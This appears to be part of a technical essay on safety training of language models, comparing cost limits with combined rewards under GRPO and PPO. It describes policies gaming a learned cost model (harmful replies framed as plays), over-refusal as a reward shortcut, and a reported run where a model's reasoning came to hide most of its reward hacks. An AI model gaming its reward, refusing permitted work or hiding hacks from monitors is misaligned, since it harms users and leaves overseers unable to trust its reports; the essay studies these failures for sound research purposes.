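The language models above answer directly, while many current ones write out their reasoning first. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied reasoning models from the Qwen3 and DeepSeek-R1 families in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*. They found a problem that neither a cost limit nor a weight in a combined reward can solve. On difficult harmful prompts, the responses in a GRPO group are often all unsafe. They then get the same score, so every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing about safety from that group.

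If a model answers a prompt safely with probability *p*, the chance that a group of G responses contains both safe and unsafe ones is

1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G

With *p* at 1 per cent and groups of eight, the chance that a group contains both safe and unsafe responses is under 8 per cent, so more than nine groups in ten give no signal. An adjustable penalty with a safe/unsafe cost would not help, because the standardised cost in those groups is zero, and multiplying it by a larger λ still gives zero. A cost model that ranks unsafe responses by severity would still distinguish between them, which is the advantage Dai and colleagues claim for harm rankings.

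Chen and colleagues instead show the model a safe example response to each harmful prompt. Their method, Beacon, uses a combined reward with no cost limit. The reward is a safety score for harmful prompts, and for harmless ones it is the lower of the safety score and the average of safety, usefulness and honesty, so a safe but useless refusal scores poorly. Beacon also concentrates on the responses that differ most within a group and applies a KL penalty only to harmless prompts.

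The table gives results for the eight-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. The error rate averages the rates of harmful responses on three benchmarks and the rate of refusals of harmless prompts on a fourth.

| Method | Average safety error | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety training | 19.57% | 0.4% |
| GRPO | 15.52% | 2.0% |
| GDPO | 16.10% | 1.6% |
| Fine-tuning on examples, then GRPO | 12.49% | 1.6% |
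| Beacon | 1.88% | 1.2% |

GDPO, which standardises each reward separately, was no safer here than ordinary GRPO, although separate standardisation had helped in driving. Both methods depend on differences in reward within the group.

When Chen and colleagues removed only the special combined reward from Beacon, refusals of harmless prompts rose from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, while the average error barely changed, from 1.88 to 2.04 per cent. When they removed only the safe examples, the error rose to 4.68 per cent and refusals stayed low. A carefully designed combined reward can therefore prevent most over-refusal without a cost limit, at least when the developer knows which training prompts are harmful. Chen and colleagues did not test a cost limit with the same safe examples, so it is unclear whether a limit would improve on this reward. Their largest model had 14 billion parameters, and it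 is also unclear whether either result holds for much larger models.

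## How a policy can exploit a learned cost model

A cost limit applies to the cost model's scores, and a policy can lower those scores without becoming safer. A policy can also exploit a combined reward, so the important question is whether a separate cost with a limit reduces or worsens the problem.

Asking people to judge responses throughout training is expensive, so research on this kind of exploitation often uses a substitute. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2023) uses a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. A second reward model, the proxy, is trained on the gold model's labels, and the policy is trained against the proxy. The proxy score keeps rising during training, but past a certain point the gold score can fall.

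### Less pressure below the limit

With a fixed-weight reward of R − C, the reward rises by one point for every point the cost falls. Lowering the cost of a harmless recipe from −5 to −15 adds as much reward as ten points of helpfulness, although the recipe can hardly become safer. The easiest way to lower the cost may be to exploit a quirk of the cost model, such as unusually low scores for text that ends with a warning. If training instead sets a limit on the average cost, the weight on the cost, λ, falls while the average is below that limit. Once λ is near zero, lowering the cost adds almost nothing to the reward, so training gives the policy little incentive to exploit such quirks.

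But this holds only when the limit is easy to meet. If the most rewarding responses are harmful, λ settles at a positive value and the policy is again maximising a reward with a fixed weight on cost. The policy then benefits from a misleadingly low cost score for the recipe, because it lowers the average cost enough to allow a harmful response to someone else within the limit. RePO avoids this by treating every cost below zero as zero.

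Recording reward and cost separately also makes some failures easier to see. A combined score of 5 could come from a reward of 5 and a cost of 0, or from a reward of 12 and a cost of 7, and a developer who records only the combined score can't tell which. Even separate scores don't show harm that the cost model fails to detect.

### How rare mistakes become common

Suppose a chatbot receives requests for help with crimes. Before training, 40 per cent of its responses are harmful. The cost model detects 98 per cent of the harmful ones but misses those written as scenes from a play.

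| Response | Share before training | Reward | Learned cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 60% | 1 | −2 |
| Harmful, detected | 39.2% | 5 | 4 |
| Harmful, missed | 0.8% | 5 | −2 |

As before, the best policy under a KL penalty multiplies each share by exp((R − λC) / β) and rescales the results. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. The next table sets λ to 1.

| Policy | Safe | Harmful, detected | Harmful, missed | Average learned cost |
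|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 39.2% | 0.8% | 0.35 |
| β = 2 | 75% | 18% | 7% | −0.92 |
| β = 1 | 55% | 5% | 40% | −1.71 |
| β = 0.5 | 2% | Almost 0% | 98% | −2.00 |

Mild optimisation reduces the chatbot's share of harmful responses from 40 to 25 per cent. Stronger optimisation raises it to 45 and then 98 per cent, while the average learned cost keeps improving. When β is 1, the cost model misses 89 per cent of the harmful responses, compared with 2 per cent before optimisation. The cost model has not changed, so it would still do as well as before on a test set of the original responses.

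A heavier penalty would not solve the problem, because the cost model assigns the same cost to safe responses and to the harmful ones it misses. Their relative shares therefore depend only on the reward. With β at 1, even an unlimited λ would leave 42 per cent of responses harmful.

Separating the scores can make this worse, because Safe RLHF's reward model is meant to ignore harm. If it instead deducted 3 points for harm, the missed responses would earn 2 points each, and with β and λ at 1 they would make up only 3.5 per cent of the total. The deduction helps only if the reward model detects harm that the cost model misses, which is more likely if the two were trained on different data. A single model of overall preferences provides no such second check.

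In practice, training does not reach the best policy, and a chatbot that never writes a play will not learn that plays score well. But if 0.8 per cent of a chatbot's responses were plays, a batch of 128 would contain about one, and PPO would make similar responses more likely each time one appeared.

Harm that no training score measures can also persist or grow during training. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) adapted small grid games that have a visible reward and, in some cases, a separate safety score hidden from the agent. Training language models on the visible reward raised it but didn't improve the hidden score, and sometimes lowered it. The models could already use a strategy that earned some reward, and they settled on it before finding a safer one. Using larger models, up to 14 billion parameters, or prompts that encouraged exploration did not solve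 this. The games had no learned cost, so the results show only what can happen when a cost model misses a harm.

### Capping each score

Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, used limits to prevent over-optimisation directly. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. One score measured how closely the model's reply matched the wording of the original reply, and the other measured whether the two had the same intent, such as asking a question. Instead of human ratings, they used an average of other automatic measures of the wording's quality and diversity.

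Policies trained on either score alone, without a KL penalty, at first did better on the evaluation as the score rose, then did worse. The turning point is called a proxy point because the score is no longer a useful proxy beyond it. The two scores were correlated, so the best pair of values differed from the two separate turning points.

They then used the proxy points as limits in several ways, including these three.

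| Method | What the policy aims for | Limit on each score |
|---|---|---|
| All-PPO | The highest weighted sum of the scores | At most its proxy point |
| μ-PPO | Staying close to the starting model | At least its proxy point |
| ξ-PPO | Staying close to the starting model | Exactly its proxy point |

μ-PPO and ξ-PPO did best in the evaluation, ahead of ordinary PPO with fixed weights. The researchers had chosen the fixed weights from ten trial runs, the same number they used to find the proxy points, so the comparison was reasonably fair. ξ-PPO also coped better than ordinary PPO when training lasted three times as long. All-PPO did less well, which they attribute to unstable training.

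Safe RLHF's limit is most like μ-PPO's, since a maximum cost is the same as a minimum level of safety. Under μ-PPO, the intent score rose past its proxy point, which the researchers suggest may explain why the method finished slightly behind ξ-PPO. ξ-PPO's multiplier can become negative, so the policy loses reward for overshooting. Safe RLHF keeps λ positive, so the policy isn't penalized if the cost falls too far. Its first-round policy ended far below the limit, and we can't tell from the cost score alone whether people would consider its responses safer than ones just under the limit.

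The caps have to be fairly accurate. Setting them 10 per cent too low made the policy improve faster at first but level off at a worse result, while setting them 10 per cent too high led to over-optimisation. Moskovitz and colleagues developed a version that searches for the caps during a single, longer run, which uses much less computation. They warn that the search may have been easy in their test because only a small range of caps was possible.

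Every version needs a trusted evaluation. For a cost model, developers would have to pause training regularly, ask people to judge new responses, and find the cost below which people no longer see improvement in safety. Stopping training early needs the same human judgements and is less flexible, because the reward and the cost may stop being useful at different points in training.

A cap may not be enough even when the policy stays within it. In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025) reimplemented the method as a baseline for their own. They trained Alpaca-7B against a single proxy and used a larger gold model to judge the results. The cap kept the proxy score near its threshold, but the gold score kept changing. They concluded that the proxy score alone may not show when over-optimisation begins. Similarly, a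 chatbot's average predicted cost could stay at −3 while harmful responses that the cost model misses gradually replace safe ones.

### When one score drowns out another

A policy can also exploit a set of scores by raising one and neglecting the rest. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) found in *MO-GRPO* that this can happen when GRPO merges scores before standardising them, because the score that varies most then has the most influence. Their method, MO-GRPO, standardises each score before merging them. Girgis and colleagues later used the same remedy with cost limits.

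Ichihara and colleagues trained models to translate English into easily readable Japanese, scoring accuracy and readability separately. Under GRPO, a Llama model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped using Japanese. One output was a shortened version of the English sentence, which scored 0.99 for readability. The table gives the Llama model's average scores and how often GPT-4o-mini preferred its translations to the original model's.

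| Training | Accuracy | Readability | Preferred to the original model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.67 | 50.0% |
| GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Neglecting accuracy did less harm with another model, Sarashina. GRPO again raised readability at the expense of accuracy, but GPT-4o-mini still rated the result better than the original 66.0 per cent of the time. For MO-GRPO, the figure was 76.8 per cent.

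The study did not include a safety cost, but the same problem could arise between helpfulness and harm. If helpfulness scores vary much more than costs, GRPO may largely ignore safety. A cost limit should help, because λ rises while the measured cost is above the limit. Standardising the scores gives them similar influence but doesn't make them more accurate.

### Refusal as a shortcut

A policy that refuses too often may be exploiting a reward that counts safety but not usefulness. It isn't exploiting a mistake in the cost model. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (Miao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) lists over-cautious answers among the forms of reward hacking that can appear as training continues.

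They also propose a way to detect hacking without new human labels. In their reward model's internal representation, hacked responses were far from the starting model's ordinary responses. A developer can therefore track the share of responses that are statistical outliers and stop training if it rises. This might catch a drift into stock refusals, but it would be less useful against harmful responses whose representations are close to those of ordinary ones.

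*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that had to answer harmless questions about images and refuse risky ones. One reward checked only the form of the response and strongly favoured refusals. Another also compared the response with keywords from a reference answer. The table shows the share of responses that a much larger model classed as reward hacking.

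| Model size, in parameters | Reward for form only | Reward that also checks the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 42.6% | 25.5% |
| 4 billion | 33.2% | 16.6% |
| 32 billion | 18.3% | 11.9% |

The reward favoured refusals and produced them, and using a larger model only partly solved the problem. With the form-only reward, the judge rated 54.9 per cent of the 32-billion-parameter model's responses worse than those from before reinforcement learning, compared with 26.4 per cent when the reward also checked the answer. Hacking was more common on ambiguous questions, where it appeared in 48.1 per cent of the smallest model's responses under the form-only reward.

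Yao and colleagues also tested whether the failures were already present before reinforcement learning. They looked only at responses that earned more reward than the earlier model's responses. In several settings, hacking was more common in this group than among all responses, which suggests that training had created new failures.

Adding another check sometimes increased hacking. When a third reward used keywords to test whether the response referred to evidence in the image, the smallest model's hacking rose from 25.5 to 27.7 per cent on clear questions and from 30.6 to 36.7 per cent on ambiguous ones. On chart questions, where a capable vision model did the checking, hacking fell. This supports the concern that a second score can give a policy something else to exploit, though a well-trained cost model should be more reliable than a list of keywords.

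The choice of algorithm also affected how often the models hacked the reward. In an extreme test, the models earned 5 points for one exact refusal phrase and lost a point for anything else. The judge classed 48 to 53 per cent of responses as hacking with GRPO, compared with 67 to 68 per cent with RLOO, another common algorithm. Yao and colleagues think GRPO's standardisation weakened the extreme reward and so slowed the exploitation.

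The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) compares a safety-only reward with one that also penalises excessive refusal. The researchers used their safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, to train a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with each reward. The model trained with the safety-only reward had almost perfect safety scores but refused extremely often. That model did slightly worse than before on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of general requests, and about as well on mathematics, coding and science tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could easily have missed the refusals.

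With the refusal penalty, the model avoided this problem, and its safety score still rose from about 60 to over 97, as measured by WildGuard, a separate classifier. The training used a combined reward with no cost limit, so this result is further evidence that over-refusal can be prevented without one.

A separate helpfulness reward discourages needless refusals only if the reward model scores them as unhelpful. If polite refusals get a high reward, refusing scores well for both helpfulness and safety, and no value of λ can make a useful answer score higher overall.

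### Out-of-date cost models

A cost model learns from the responses of an earlier policy, so its accuracy may fall as the policy changes. Dai, Chen and colleagues measured this for reward models. They treated a response as unfamiliar if it contained a word, or part of a word, that was effectively never used at that point in the reward model's training data. The reward model agreed with the gold model on 75.91 per cent of comparisons involving familiar responses, but on only 58.10 per cent of those involving unfamiliar ones. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Unfamiliar responses also became more common as training continued.

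Their solution was to give unfamiliar continuations the lowest possible value and leave the value of familiar ones unchanged. This kept the proxy and gold scores rising together for all three proxy sizes they tested. It may also be a good way to protect a cost model, but they left the use of several reward models to future work. It also can't correct mistakes about familiar text, so if labellers wrongly marked plays in the training data as safe, the policy could still write them.

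The other remedy is to collect new labels and retrain, as Safe RLHF did in each round. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested this over four rounds with a small policy, an even smaller proxy, and labels from a gold model with seven billion parameters. The gap between the proxy and gold scores narrowed with each round, but most methods improved little after the third, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth.

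The best results came from training each new proxy on the labels from every round and restarting the policy from the original fine-tuned model. Averaging the proxies from different rounds was not clearly better than using the latest one, although combining worked better with larger proxies.

Restarting the policy mattered because over-optimisation was hard to undo. When each round continued from the last policy, the average gold score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even with a newly trained proxy. Starting from a blend of old and new policies worked better on average but did not fix the worst cases. If a policy has exploited a cost model, developers may therefore need to discard the policy as well as retrain the cost model.

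New labels would be especially useful in the crime example, because exploitation makes the cost model's mistake easier to find. Harmful plays that the cost model misses rise from 8 in 1,000 responses before training to about 400 in 1,000 with β at 1, so labellers reading a small sample would soon notice them. They would need to read the new responses before users do.

Retraining depends on human labellers recognising the harm. In the study by Wolf and colleagues, the gold model's output was correct by definition and was always the same for the same response. Human labellers disagree with one another, and a subtle error in medical advice may mislead them in every round. As a policy becomes safer, each round also contains fewer examples of serious harm to learn from, unless red-teaming supplies them.

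### Judges that share the cost model's mistakes

Many studies evaluate a trained policy with the same cost model it trained against, or with a model trained on the same labels. In the crime example, the original cost model would classify only 5 per cent of the β = 1 policy's responses as harmful, when 45 per cent actually are.

A second cost model helps only to the extent that it makes different mistakes from the first. Suppose it also misses 2 per cent of harmful responses before training, and the first model misses half of these too. The second model would classify about 25 per cent of the trained policy's responses as harmful, which is much better but still far too low. Bai and colleagues compared models trained on separate halves of their data, which can reveal this kind of gap. The comparison would not reveal a misconception about harm that the labellers shared, because both halves would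 contain it.

The comparison of SafeDPO with Safe RLHF showed that the choice of judge matters. The Qwen3Guard researchers used Qwen3Guard to plot safety during training, so WildGuard's final scores are the stronger evidence. Yao and colleagues did not use their judge in training on the safety questions, although they did use it in training for some of the chart questions. Their judge was still a model from the same family as the models it assessed.

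Gold models have a similar weakness. They show clearly whether a policy has exploited the proxy, but a rising gold score is not direct evidence that people would prefer the responses. Dai, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that human preferences vary more than a model's.

Penalising a warning sign can also make it less useful for monitoring. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes one small training run in which a penalty was misapplied to the model's written reasoning. Afterwards, terms associated with reward hacking fell by 61 per cent, while the share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

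For a cost model, this is a reason to keep at least one test of harm out of training, preferably one based on new human judgements. If developers keep adjusting the policy until it passes the test, they may select for the test's mistakes too.

### Comparing a cost model with a combined reward

None of these studies directly compares how much a policy exploits a cost model trained on human labels with how much it exploits a combined reward. The experiment by Moskovitz and colleagues comes closest, because it tested the same two scores both with fixed weights and with limits. But neither score measured harm, and no people judged the results.

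A direct test could start with one language model and one set of responses, labelled for helpfulness, harm and overall preference. Researchers would train policies with a cost limit, with a fixed-weight reward, and with a single reward model of overall preferences. At several points in training, people other than the original labellers would judge new responses from each policy. The researchers could then compare the policies at equal levels of helpfulness, because otherwise a policy that refuses everything would look the safest.

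They would also need to include prompts on which the cost model makes mistakes. If the cost-limited policy gave fewer harmful responses to those prompts than the other two policies did, that would be good evidence that a limit makes exploitation less likely.
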